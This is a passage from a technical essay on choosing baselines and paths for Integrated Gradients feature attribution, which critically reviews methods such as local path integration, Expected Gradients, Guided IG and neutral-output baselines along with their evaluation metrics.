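For functions with a smoothly changing gradient, Lundstrom and colleagues give a guarantee. Suppose that feature $i$ has a range of length $R$, that its slope never exceeds $M$ in size, and that the gradient never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. The attribution of feature $i$ then changes by at most

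$$M + \tfrac12 R L$$

times the distance the input moves.

Smoothing a ReLU network makes the guarantee apply, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. For example, the softplus function can replace the ReLU in $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and it comes closer to the ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. The slope is at most 1 and $L$ is $\alpha/2$, so for features between 0 and 1 the limit is $1 + \alpha/4$, or 26 when $\alpha = 100$. The guarantee therefore weakens as the smoothed network gets closer to the original.

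To measure stability on real images, Miglani and colleagues changed each pixel by a small random amount, ten times per image, and recorded the largest relative change in the attributions. For Inception-v3 it was 53% with the early part of the path, 57% with the whole path and 67% with the late part, and the other networks again showed the same order. The gradients closest to the input were thus the least stable, although weak dependence is meant to make explanations steadier. A jump in the gradient is still accurate, because the network's slope does change at the border, so it is a defect only for users who want similar inputs to have similar explanations.

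### Whether completeness is worth wanting

The argument for a shared region depends on completeness, which some critics would rather drop. One of them commented on the forum post *Interpretability*, which defends IG as a way to measure how strongly units in neighbouring layers interact. The commenter does not think we need or want completeness, doubts that any sensible attribution method can satisfy it, even outside machine learning, and sees no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. A defender of the post replied that completeness keeps attributions properly normalized and that unbounded numbers hardly seem like attributions, though neither claimed to be confident.

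The reply overstates what completeness does. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but doesn't limit their size. For example, a rise of 1 can be split into attributions of 10 and −9. The post also gives up completeness in practice. To measure interactions over a whole dataset, it takes the root mean square of the attributions for individual examples. These averages don't add up to the change in output, but they are still workable, according to the post.

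The objection about the derivative at the baseline is stronger, at least for someone interested in the model's behaviour at the input. IG gives the slope at a distant baseline the same weight as the slope at the input. This does no harm when the baseline and the input are in the same region, since both slopes are the same. Bilodeau and colleagues raise the related objection that making attributions sum to a meaningful total does not in general help predict how a model will respond to a change.

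Completeness is useful when someone wants to explain a particular change. Suppose an insurer's model raises a customer's premium from 300 to 500 dollars after several facts about the customer change over a year. The customer can reasonably expect the reasons to add up to 200 dollars. The natural baseline is last year's record, whichever region it is in. With a closer baseline, chosen to satisfy weak dependence, the attributions would explain a smaller increase than the one the customer asked about.

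If the customer instead asks which fact to change next, we can use the gradient for small changes, without any baseline, and evaluate the model at altered records for larger ones. It is therefore convenient when the two records happen to lie in the same region, because the same gradient can be used for both questions, but this is not a good reason to choose a different baseline.

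## Local path integration and real networks

In a network with two inputs, one can pick a baseline in the input's linear region by hand. This is much harder for a photograph with more than 100,000 pixel values, and an invented baseline may be unlike anything the network was trained on. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed taking baselines from the training images instead. Their method, local path integration (LPI), averages gradients along straight paths that start at images with outputs similar to the input's.

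### Finding the neighbours

To prepare LPI for each network, Yang and colleagues run the network on all the training images and store its outputs, each a list of one score per class. They divide the stored outputs into clusters with K-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that the outputs lie close to their nearest centre. They cluster outputs instead of images because a list of a thousand scores is much easier to handle than a photograph.

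Then they run K-means again inside each cluster to form $m$ smaller groups. The image closest to the centre of each group becomes a reference, and its weight is the group's share of the cluster.

To explain a new image, local path integration finds the cluster its output belongs to and draws references from that cluster. For each reference, it computes one gradient at a random point on the path from the reference to the input and multiplies it by the displacement. The attribution is the average of these products. Expected Gradients works the same way but draws references from the whole training set.

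Yang and colleagues use the clusters to approximate linear regions, arguing that the network behaves similarly for all images in a cluster. But similar outputs do not imply the same formula. The continuous example $x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ outputs 12 at both $(4,2)$ and $(0,4)$, but its gradient is $(3,1)$ at the first point and $(1,3)$ at the second. The clusters are also very coarse. There are nine for one ImageNet network and seven for another, so an average cluster has to hold the images of more than a hundred classes.

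Even if every cluster were a linear region, LPI would violate weak dependence, because all inputs in a cluster share the same fixed references.

The references are also meant to represent the absence of features. The paper argues that a large enough sample from the neighbourhood will contain pixel values very different from the input's, and that this helps with saturation. But LPI can help with saturation only if its paths leave the input's linear region, however much the pixels differ.

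### A weight applied twice

Suppose the references are $r_1, \dots, r_m$ with weights $p_1, \dots, p_m$ that add up to 1. For completeness, the attributions should sum on average to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \big(f(x) - f(r_j)\big),$$

which is the output at the input minus the weighted mean output of the references. To get this, one can draw each reference with probability $p_j$ and take a plain average. Equation 6 in the paper draws the references from this distribution but also multiplies each result by the density. The expected sum is then

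$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j^2 \big(f(x) - f(r_j)\big),$$

so completeness fails even in expectation.

With equal weights, the error doesn't change the ranking, because it shrinks every attribution by the same factor, which is 20 if there are 20 references. Unequal weights can change the ranking. Suppose IG gives $(1, 0)$ for a reference with weight 0.8 and $(0, 6)$ for one with weight 0.2. The correct average is $(0.8, 1.2)$, which ranks $x_2$ first. Applying the weights twice gives $(0.64, 0.24)$, which ranks $x_1$ first.

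The error may only be in the notation. The text around the equations also describes integrating over all $m$ references "weighted by the density". If a program uses every reference once and sums the weighted results, completeness holds in expectation, but not exactly in any single run, because one gradient at a random point only estimates the average gradient along a path.

### The ImageNet test

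Yang and colleagues tested LPI on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the networks VGG-16 and ResNet-34. They compared it with plain gradients, IG, Expected Gradients and Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which starts its path from an image altered to fool the network. IG and AGI used 20 steps per image. Expected Gradients and LPI used 20 references and computed one gradient for each.

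In the insertion game, the tester starts from a blank image and adds the original pixels, beginning with those an attribution ranks highest. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output, so a high score is good. In the deletion game, the tester removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and a low score is good. In the table below, the difference is insertion minus deletion:

| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 difference | ResNet-34 insertion | ResNet-34 deletion | ResNet-34 difference |
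|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.356 | −0.001 |
| Plain gradients | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.214 | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.489 | 0.425 | 0.064 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 0.526 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.300 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.253 |
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 0.547 | 0.257 | 0.290 |

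The table supports the abstract's claim that LPI consistently outperforms existing path methods. But the claim in the results section that LPI beats "all the related methods" on every measure is not true for ResNet-34, where plain gradients have a better deletion score (0.175, against 0.257 for LPI) and a larger difference.

IG's deletion score of 0.425 on ResNet-34 is even stranger, because it is worse than the 0.356 for a random order. In the insertion game on the same network, IG does far better than random. Both surprising numbers also appear in the table's VGG-16 results, 0.175 as LPI's deletion score and 0.425 as IG's insertion score. A copying error is therefore possible, but the paper contains no correction.

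The comparison with Expected Gradients comes closest to testing whether nearby references help, since both methods use the same number of references and gradients. LPI leads by 0.044 and 0.021 on insertion, but only by 0.005 and 0.002 on deletion. This lead may have another cause, because LPI also selects representative images from the centres of groups, while Expected Gradients draws its references at random.

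Yang and colleagues report that LPI with five references beats Expected Gradients with 20, and that Expected Gradients improves with more references. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include neighbours of the input. But a larger sample also reduces random error, which would improve the scores even if the sample contained no neighbours.

Two choices may have favoured LPI. Yang and colleagues chose the number of clusters "empirically", and they plotted performance against that number using the same validation images as in the main test. They also ran IG with only 20 steps, far fewer than Sotoudeh and Thakur needed for accurate attributions on much smaller images.

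Most importantly for the argument about baselines, the paper does not check whether LPI's paths stay in one linear region. Comparing activation patterns at both ends of each path would have been a simple first check. Without one, good scores are evidence for the method but not for the theory behind it.

### What DiffID measures

Yang and colleagues also introduced a metric called DiffID, for "difference between insertion and deletion". The tester makes two copies of an image, one keeping a given share of the highest-ranked pixels and the other keeping the same share of the lowest-ranked, and replaces the missing pixels with the image's mean. The score is the output for the first copy minus that for the second. The tester repeats this for different shares.

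For example, take the model $3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, with missing features set to 0. If an attribution ranks $x_1$ first, one copy of the input keeps $x_1$ and the other keeps $x_2$, so the score is $3 - 1 = 2$. The opposite ranking scores $-2$.

The printed definition of DiffID mistakenly has the deletion game remove the least important pixels. This produces the same image as inserting the most important ones, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out for these games in general. If both games filled in the missing pixels the same way, the score would always be zero. Deletion has to remove the most important pixels for the metric to work. The area under the DiffID curve is then the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is essentially the gap that Miglani and colleagues measured in 2020.

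A random order scores nearly the same in both games in the table, which suggests that both fill in missing pixels the same way. If so, the differences between the two games' scores should match DiffID, and plain gradients would beat LPI on ResNet-34 by this metric too, contrary to the paper's summary.

In such tests, a half-blank photograph looks unlike the training data, so the output may change because the image looks odd and not because it has lost information. DiffID is meant to reduce this known problem. Yang and colleagues argue that much of the effect cancels because both copies are altered, though they concede that some of the problem remains. The effect cancels only if both alterations disturb the network equally, which may not be true when one copy shows a dog without its lawn and the other shows a lawn with a dog-shaped hole.

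### Later tests

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, list DiffID among the tests whose altered images make the results less reliable. In the test they propose, they train a network to output a chosen class whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image, so they know the trigger's pixels are responsible for that output. They then replace the pixels an attribution ranks highest with those from the clean image, which removes the trigger quickly if the attribution is good.

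The comparison covered nine methods, including LPI, on three sets of images. Methods based on gradients near the input tended to do better, while path methods gave more consistent results across the datasets. SmoothGrad and AGI were best at locating the important pixels, ahead of LPI. But a trigger is an artificial shortcut, so a method that finds it easily may still do poorly on ordinary photographs.

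The 2024 experiments also included a correction from Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation*. They criticize path methods for relying on absolute values to give sensible results, because the theory applies to signed attributions. Their correction estimates attributions from references it identifies as valid. It improved LPI as well as the other path methods, so LPI's own references were apparently not the best available.

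AGI came close to LPI in the 2023 table, but its standard version may not be a fair comparison for path methods. Akhtar and Jalwana object in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) that this version cuts off attributions at a threshold, which breaks the axioms. Without the cutoff, AGI did not do well against IG in their test.

The most recent results with DiffID suggest that a high score does not require a nearby baseline. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep the black baseline and change only the path. They break the difference between baseline and image into simple patterns and add the strongest ones first, so coarse shapes appear before fine detail. Compared with IG, this raised DiffID on ImageNet from 0.159 to 0.342 for ResNet18 and from 0.240 to 0.374 for VGG16, but they did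 not test LPI.

Kim and colleagues found AGI only slightly better than IG on ResNet18, at 0.164, and worse on VGG16, at 0.226. In the 2023 table, AGI was far ahead of IG on both networks. The scores are not directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues used 200 steps for IG instead of 20 and somewhat different networks and settings. But a ranking that changes this much between studies is weak evidence for any theory about where the baseline should be.

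Other researchers have also tried to stay near the input. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) defines a local space around the input and generates the intermediate points to cover that space. It claims an average improvement of 38% over the best existing methods. Like LPI's scores, this figure measures performance, not whether the gradient stays constant.

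### How many regions a path crosses

Whether LPI's paths can stay in one region depends on how large the regions are. Listing all the regions of a large network is impractical. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for networks with two hidden layers, approximating the number of regions even very roughly is NP-hard under four of the six definitions of a region they compare, so an efficient algorithm probably does not exist. Researchers therefore count regions along lines or across planes.

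The latest measurements are from *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026), which placed a plane through three images from different classes and counted the activation regions around them. It found 12,817 regions for a small classifier trained on MNIST and 78,178 for one trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. If the regions are similar in size and not too elongated, a line across the plane crosses roughly the square root of the number of regions, or about 110 for MNIST and 280 for Fashion-MNIST.

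The training method also affects the number of regions. A network trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels and teaches the network to recognize altered versions of the same image, was somewhat less accurate than the classifier and had 4,297 regions on MNIST and 8,080 on Fashion-MNIST. By the same estimate, a line across the plane would still cross dozens of regions.

In theory, a line could cross far more regions. A first layer of $n$ units can cut it into at most $n + 1$ pieces, and each later layer can cut every piece in the same way. For five layers of 32 units, the limit is $33^5$, or about 39 million pieces. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) compares exact counts along 200 random lines with this limit, and according to its title, networks use fewer regions as tasks get more complex. Hanin and Rolnick found about one region per unit, which would mean only about 160 for a network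 of this size.

Another measure of a region's size is the distance to its nearest border. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), this distance is between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For a network with 100 units, that is 0.004 to 0.015. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 shades, changing one pixel by one shade moves the image by 0.0039. A barely visible change to a few pixels may therefore be enough to leave the region if it is in the worst direction. Most directions allow longer steps, but two different photographs usually differ in thousands of pixels.

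VGG-16 and ResNet-34 have many more units than these small networks, so a straight path between two ImageNet photographs is very unlikely to stay in one activation region, even if both photographs are in the same LPI cluster. Neighbouring activation regions sometimes share a formula, but for one formula to hold along the whole path, this would have to happen at every border the path crosses.

### Borders that hardly matter

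Crossing a border sometimes changes the gradient only slightly. The function $x + 0.01\max(0, x - 1)$ has a border at $x = 1$, where its slope rises from 1 to 1.01. A baseline on the other side of this border gives almost the same attribution as one in the input's region.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, studied this in VGG and ResNet networks trained on small photographs. Their algorithm starts at one image, calculates how far it can move towards another before any unit switches, steps across that border and repeats. They compared the number of regions with the "absolute deviation", the area between the network's output along the path and a straight line joining its values at the two ends.

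The two measures can move in opposite directions. As Gamba and colleagues widened a ResNet18, the number of regions kept rising, but the absolute deviation fell along with the test error once the network was large enough to fit its training data. They point out that in large networks, several neighbouring regions may compute almost the same function.

Absolute deviation does not fully test the same-region condition, however, because it depends only on the output. In the earlier example of $|x_1| - |x_2|$ between $(-1,-1)$ and $(3,3)$, it is zero even though the gradient changes along the path.

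### Networks without linear regions

Many networks are not exactly linear on any open set, because they contain smooth activation functions such as Swish, or attention layers, whose weights depend on the input. For these networks, no baseline can satisfy the same-region condition, and weak dependence places no constraint on the attribution, because there is no linear region in which the attribution must stay constant.

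An approximate version of the condition still makes sense. As before, let $s_i(t)$ be the slope of the output in feature $i$ at the point $t$ of the straight path, so that $s_i(1)$ is the slope at the input. The average distance between them is

$$v_i = \int_0^1 \big| s_i(t) - s_i(1) \big| \, dt .$$

If the whole path lies in one linear region, every $v_i$ is zero. In any network where IG exists and completeness holds, $v_i$ limits how far IG can differ from the gradient at the input times the displacement:

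$$\big| \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') - (x_i - x_i')\, s_i(1) \big| \le |x_i - x_i'| \, v_i .$$

This follows because the left side is the size of the displacement times the mean difference between the slopes, and a mean difference cannot exceed the mean of the absolute differences. Finding $v_i$ takes almost no extra computation, since IG already computes the gradients along the path.

For $|x_1| - |x_2|$ on the path above, the slopes differ by 2 from those at the input over the first quarter of the path, so $v_i = 0.5$ for both features. Both displacements are 4, so the limit is 2, and IG differs from the gradient times the displacement by exactly 2 in each feature.

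The continuous example shows what happens when we smooth a network. With the baseline $(3,1)$ and the input $(6,2)$, the path lies in one region and IG is $(9,1)$. Now replace the ReLU with the softplus function $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$:

| Activation | Average gradient | Gradient at the input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(9, 1)$ |
| Softplus, $\alpha = 10$ | $(3.00, 1.00)$ | $(3.00, 1.00)$ | $(9.00, 1.00)$ |
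| Softplus, $\alpha = 1$ | $(2.74, 1.26)$ | $(2.91, 1.09)$ | $(8.21, 1.26)$ |

With $\alpha = 10$ there is no linear region, but the gradient is so close to constant that this makes no practical difference. With $\alpha = 1$, $v_i$ is 0.17 for both features, and the baseline is no longer a good substitute for one in the same linear region as the input.

Attention can be almost linear too. Suppose an attention layer averages two signals, $x$ and 0, and also uses $x$ and 0 as the scores that determine their weights. Its output is

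$$\frac{x e^x}{e^x + 1},$$

which is the Swish function. Its slope is 0.5 at $x = 0$ and about 1.09 at $x = 2$, so the function is clearly curved there. Between $x = 10$ and $x = 12$, however, the slope changes by less than 0.001, because nearly all the weight is already on one signal. A path along which the attention weights hardly move can thus behave much like a path inside a linear region, provided the other layers are nearly linear there too.

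The gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output is a cruder warning sign. If the gradient were constant along the path, a single step would leave no gap. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured this gap for paths through points that represent words, in two language models with attention. In one comparison, its own method left a gap of 25% for DistilBERT and 26% for BERT, and an earlier method left 33% and 44%. The gradient therefore changed considerably between neighbouring points on these paths. A small gap would be weaker evidence of a steady gradient, because adding points shrinks the gap without making the gradient steadier.

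How small $v_i$ has to be depends on the use. Ranking features only requires a value too small to change the order, but reporting amounts in dollars may require a stricter limit.

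## Choosing a reference point for a purpose

Sundararajan and colleagues published IG with advice on choosing a baseline, and most later proposals respond to some part of that advice. It conflicts with the same-region condition, and neither specifies what the explanation is for.

### The 2017 advice

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the output. In a chemistry model, for example, their baseline is a molecule with all its features set to zero, and they report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages make sense only if the baseline scores close to zero.

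The advice works for probabilities but not for logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, yet it moves a baseline's logit from 0 to 5.

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to have a score near zero and also to carry no signal at all, as with a black image or pure noise. The second condition is needed because adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a network's output, can also score near zero. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope can have a score of zero for "elephant", but attributions that use it as the baseline may reflect traces of the microscope.

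An adversarial baseline can make IG's attributions uninformative, even for a linear model. Suppose the model gives a 10,000-pixel image a score of 1, with weight 0.01 on half the pixels and −0.01 on the other half. Moving every pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$, to zero. Hardly anyone would notice the change to the image. With the altered image as the baseline, IG gives every pixel the same attribution, 0.0001, whatever the original image shows.

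This baseline satisfies the same-region condition, because a linear model has only one region. If we alter every image in the same way, the attributions even satisfy weak dependence. The condition therefore does not exclude the baselines that the 2017 advice warns against.

The condition also conflicts with the other two parts of the advice. If the input is in a saturated region, where the output is constant, a baseline in the same region scores as high as the input. A baseline without the object should also leave off the units that detect the object, but a baseline in the input's activation region switches on exactly the same units as the input.

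### Black images and zeros

A black baseline is suitable for measuring what the light parts of an image contributed. It fails when the dark parts matter, because a pixel that equals the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a killer whale whose black skin receives no attribution. A baseline of any other uniform colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

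Averaging the attributions from a black and a white baseline, as a TensorFlow tutorial does, may only change which pixel value gets zero attribution. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the slope $w_i$ is the same everywhere, the two attributions are $w_i x_i$ and $w_i(x_i - 1)$. Their average is $w_i(x_i - \tfrac12)$, which is zero for mid-grey pixels.

The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to black or white, whichever is farther from its value in the input, so every pixel differs from the baseline by at least 1/2. But the result is a two-tone negative of the image, which carries a lot of signal. Similar greys can also get attributions of opposite signs even when their slopes are equal, because a pixel at 0.49 has a displacement of −0.51 and a pixel at 0.51 has a displacement of 0.51.

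### Blurred images and noise

A blurred copy of the input is a suitable baseline for measuring what the fine detail contributed. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change under blurring, so a clear sky or a smooth wall gets little attribution even if the network relies on its colour. The blur has to be strong enough to remove the object, which the user can check from the network's output for the blurred copy.

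A uniform noise baseline gives every pixel a random value. It shows no object, but some pixels will by chance be close to their values in the input and so receive almost no attribution. Averaging attributions over many noise baselines reduces this effect. Training data rarely includes such images, so the network's scores for them also need checking.

Another option is to use the input plus Gaussian noise as the baseline. Low noise keeps these baselines close to the input, but the attributions can cancel out when averaged. The noise raises a pixel as often as it lowers it, so if the network is linear over the range of the noise, each feature's average attribution is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* cuts the noise off at the limits of the pixel range, so the cancellation there is not exact. SmoothGrad avoids the cancellation by averaging the gradients without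 multiplying them by the displacement.

### Axioms for a distribution of baselines

Averaging over noise images means replacing the single baseline $x'$ with a random baseline $X'$ drawn from some distribution $D$. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the original axioms cover only single baselines, and that they have counterparts for distributions. IG averaged over $D$ satisfies the following versions:

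| Axiom | Version for a distribution $D$ |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(X')$ |
| Sensitivity(a) | If every baseline differs from $x$ only in feature $i$, and $f(x) \neq \mathbb{E} f(X')$, feature $i$ gets a non-zero attribution |
| Sensitivity(b) | A feature on which $f$ does not depend gets zero |
| Linearity | Attributions for $\alpha f + \beta g$ combine those for $f$ and $g$, if all three use the same $D$ |
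| Symmetry preservation | Two features get equal attributions if swapping them changes neither $f$ nor $D$ and they are equal in $x$ |
| Non-decreasing positivity | No attribution is negative if $f$ is non-decreasing from every baseline to $x$ |

Each version follows by averaging the single-baseline statement over the distribution. The condition for symmetry is easier to meet with a distribution. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the baselines $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give the attributions $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, respectively. Neither baseline has equal values for the two features, but a distribution that picks each baseline half the time is symmetric in the two features and gives the average attribution $(1/2, 1/2)$.

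When attributions are averaged over baselines, Sensitivity(a) must require that the output at the input differ from the mean output over the baselines. For $f(x) = x$ at the input 1, the baselines 0 and 2 give attributions of 1 and −1, which cancel with equal weights even though the feature alone determines the output. This doesn't violate Sensitivity(a), because the mean output over the baselines is 1, the same as at the input.

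### Training samples

The most common distribution is the training data. Expected Gradients uses

$$A_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - X_i')\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(X' + t(x - X')\big)\right],$$

where $X'$ is a random training example and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The attributions explain how the output differs from the model's average output on the training data. The baselines are real inputs, but the points between two photographs are blends that look like neither.

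*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* presents Expected Gradients as a way to avoid blindness to the baseline's colour. For a linear model, however, Expected Gradients gives pixel $i$ an attribution of $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}X_i')$, which is zero when the pixel is at its average value, so such a pixel can receive credit only if the model is nonlinear. Expected Gradients also needs more samples than IG before the attributions sum to the right total, because it samples baselines as well as points on the paths.

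The same article compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that the image network Inception V4 classified correctly. It replaced the highest-ranked pixels with average or blurred values and measured how fast the correct class's logit fell. Baselines that used training samples or uniform noise beat most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred pixels, which again suggests that baselines score better on tests that resemble them. When the test instead removed a box around the centre of the attributions, every baseline did about the same, and only slightly better than chance.

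Every method used 500 samples, although a constant baseline needs fewer to converge than a distribution does. The article names no best baseline.

Looking at the attribution pictures is not enough to choose a baseline either. One test in the article used handwritten digits whose top left corner encoded the correct answer, and the network relied on that corner. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector traced the digit. The edge detector's picture looked more sensible but contained no information about the network.

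### Weighting and mixing baselines

In *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that Expected Gradients gives poor baselines as much weight as good ones. For each input, they draw 5 to 10 baselines and compute IG from each. They then count how many of the top-ranked pixels they have to mask to halve the output, and weight each baseline by the inverse of that count. If the counts for two baselines are 100 and 300, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

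The formula in the paper takes the smallest number over all possible sets of pixels. That number does not depend on the baseline, so all the weights would be equal. The algorithm instead masks pixels in the order of their attributions, which is presumably what Tran and colleagues intended.

On six image networks, the weighting improved the deletion score by 24% to 35% over Expected Gradients. This is weak evidence, because baselines that do well at deletion get larger weights. Overlap with the object's outline is a more independent measure, and it rose from 0.39–0.43 to 0.45–0.49. But a network may also rely on the background, so more overlap doesn't always mean a better explanation.

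Tran and colleagues also claim that a feature gets a non-zero attribution whenever its slope is non-zero somewhere on a path from one of the baselines. The function $f(x) = x$ with baselines 0 and 2 is a counterexample, because its slope is 1 everywhere.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, keep some patches of the input, fill the others from a default image, and average IG over many such mixtures. They aim to get closer to the Shapley values that Shapley–Shubik gives.

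They argue against single baselines partly with the function $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3, so a score of zero does not determine the baseline. The choice among these three doesn't affect the attribution, because there is only one feature and by completeness it gets $f(x)$ from each baseline. When there are several features, the choice can change the attributions, as in the earlier example of the minimum, where three baselines with output zero gave three different results.

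In a small maze game, the mixtures ranked the players closer to their true Shapley order than random, zero or average baselines did. On 500 ImageNet photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest using the mixtures had about the same effect as removing those ranked highest using zero or average baselines.

The sampling may partly explain the weak result on photographs. For Shapley values, every number of kept patches should be equally likely, but the printed algorithm makes very small and very large numbers far more likely. With 49 patches, about 98% of the baselines would be either the default image itself or the input with a single patch replaced. The second kind gives attribution only to the replaced patch. The user also still has to choose the default image, so the method does not remove the problem of choosing a baseline.

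### Neutral outputs

In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) makes the most explicit attempt to derive the baseline from a question, which is why a model predicts this value and not a neutral one. The neutral value is the best constant prediction for someone who knows nothing about the case. For house prices it is the average price, and for a classifier it is the overall frequency of each class, so it need not be near zero.

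Many different inputs usually produce the neutral prediction. Hentschel averages IG over them, giving more weight to inputs that are common in the data. In practice, he weights each observation by how close its prediction is to neutral, then adjusts the weights until the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral. For classifiers, he subtracts the mean from the logits, which removes their arbitrary constant.

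His example is $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The average output is 2. At the input $(3, 0)$ the output is 4, and his results imply these attributions:

| Reference | Attribution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Average input $(0,0)$ | $(3, 0)$ | 3 |
| All the data | $(2, 0)$ | 2 |
| Neutral inputs | $(2.44, -0.44)$ | 2 |

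The average input has an output of 1, so attributions measured from it account for a rise of 3, but the question is about a rise of 2. The other two references account for the right amount but divide it differently among the features. With neutral inputs as the reference, $x_2$ gets −0.44 although its value is exactly average, because inputs with a neutral prediction have an average $x_2$ of 0.44.

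Hentschel says his method inherits the axioms of IG, but it violates linearity because the set of neutral inputs changes with the model. For $(x_1 - 1)^2$ alone, the method gives $(2, 0)$ at this input, and for $x_2$ alone it gives $(0, 0)$. These add up to $(2, 0)$, not $(2.44, -0.44)$. Tran and colleagues' weights also depend on the model, so their method can violate linearity too.

Neutral inputs may also be scarce. Hentschel's test on small images of digits uses a network with 98.1% accuracy and a log loss of 0.062, which corresponds to a typical probability of 94% for the correct digit. Few images can therefore have an output near 10% for each digit. The reference images are probably neutral only on average, because confident predictions for different digits balance out, although the definition requires each image to be neutral.

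His comparisons are useful even if one rejects his question. On the digits, he ranked pixels by their average importance over 540 test images. The rankings from the average image, Expected Gradients and neutral inputs correlated at about 0.99 with each other, but only at about 0.75 with the ranking from a black baseline. Agreement was much weaker on individual images, where Expected Gradients and neutral inputs gave the same most important pixel only 55% of the time. In a model of house prices, the most important feature differed from the one under neutral inputs for 17% to 20% of the houses. A choice of baseline that hardly affects a summary of the whole model can therefore still change the explanation given to one person.

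Hentschel calls the other references biased, but they are biased only for answering his question. He accepts that other questions need other references. For example, someone whose loan application was rejected might want to compare it with accepted ones.

### Language models

Sundararajan and colleagues zero the word embeddings in their translation system but leave the markers for the start and end of the sentence unchanged, so these markers get no attribution. They justify zero embeddings by arguing that training gives unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents no importance, even though no real text contains it.

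This argument is weaker for many current language models, which rescale each word's vector to a standard length before processing it further. The rescaling removes the difference between long and short vectors. It can also squeeze the change in output into a tiny part of the path. A one-feature version is

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 10^{-6}}} .$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to almost 1 at $x = 1$, but it has already reached 0.995 at $x = 0.01$. With 100 evenly spaced steps, the usual sum gives IG as about 0.012 instead of 1. The effect is less extreme in a full language model because the model also passes the original vectors on to later layers. Anyone who uses zero embeddings should compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output, and place more steps near zero if the two disagree.

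An alternative baseline is the embedding of a token already in the model's vocabulary, such as a padding or mask token. This token is a valid input, but it may have acquired its own meaning in training. The straight path from its embedding to a word's embedding also passes through vectors that don't represent any word.

A concrete question can make IG unnecessary. To find out how one word affected the answer, we can replace it with another and compare the outputs. This takes only two runs of the model, and IG would attribute the whole difference to the replaced word anyway. IG is useful when several words change and we want to divide the effect among them.

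### Why a better path does not settle the baseline

Some researchers change the path and keep the baseline. In Guided IG, the path starts at the baseline, and each step moves only about 10% of the pixels towards their input values. These are the pixels with the smallest slopes among those that have not yet reached those values. This is meant to avoid steep slopes that have nothing to do with the object.

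The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the baseline determines what they explain. If a pixel has the same value in the baseline and the input, its value doesn't change along the path, so the black parts of a killer whale receive zero attribution with a black baseline.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* reports how well the attributions match regions that people marked as relevant. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a random ranking, and higher scores mean a better match. The anchored version returns to the straight line at 20 points.

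| Images | Method | Black | Black and white | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | IG | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet | Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| ImageNet | Guided IG, anchored | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
| Retinal scans | IG | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Retinal scans | Guided IG | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retinal scans | Guided IG, anchored | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

The paper concludes that Guided IG performs well whatever the baseline. That conclusion is fair for ImageNet, but on the retinal scans, Guided IG without anchors drops almost to chance with random baselines. The best baseline for IG also differs between ImageNet and the retinal scans.

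Blur IG's path starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so the blurred copy is its baseline, although the paper lists the method as needing none.

### The choices side by side

In the table below, a neutral score means either an output near zero or, in Hentschel's sense, the best prediction made without any information about the case.

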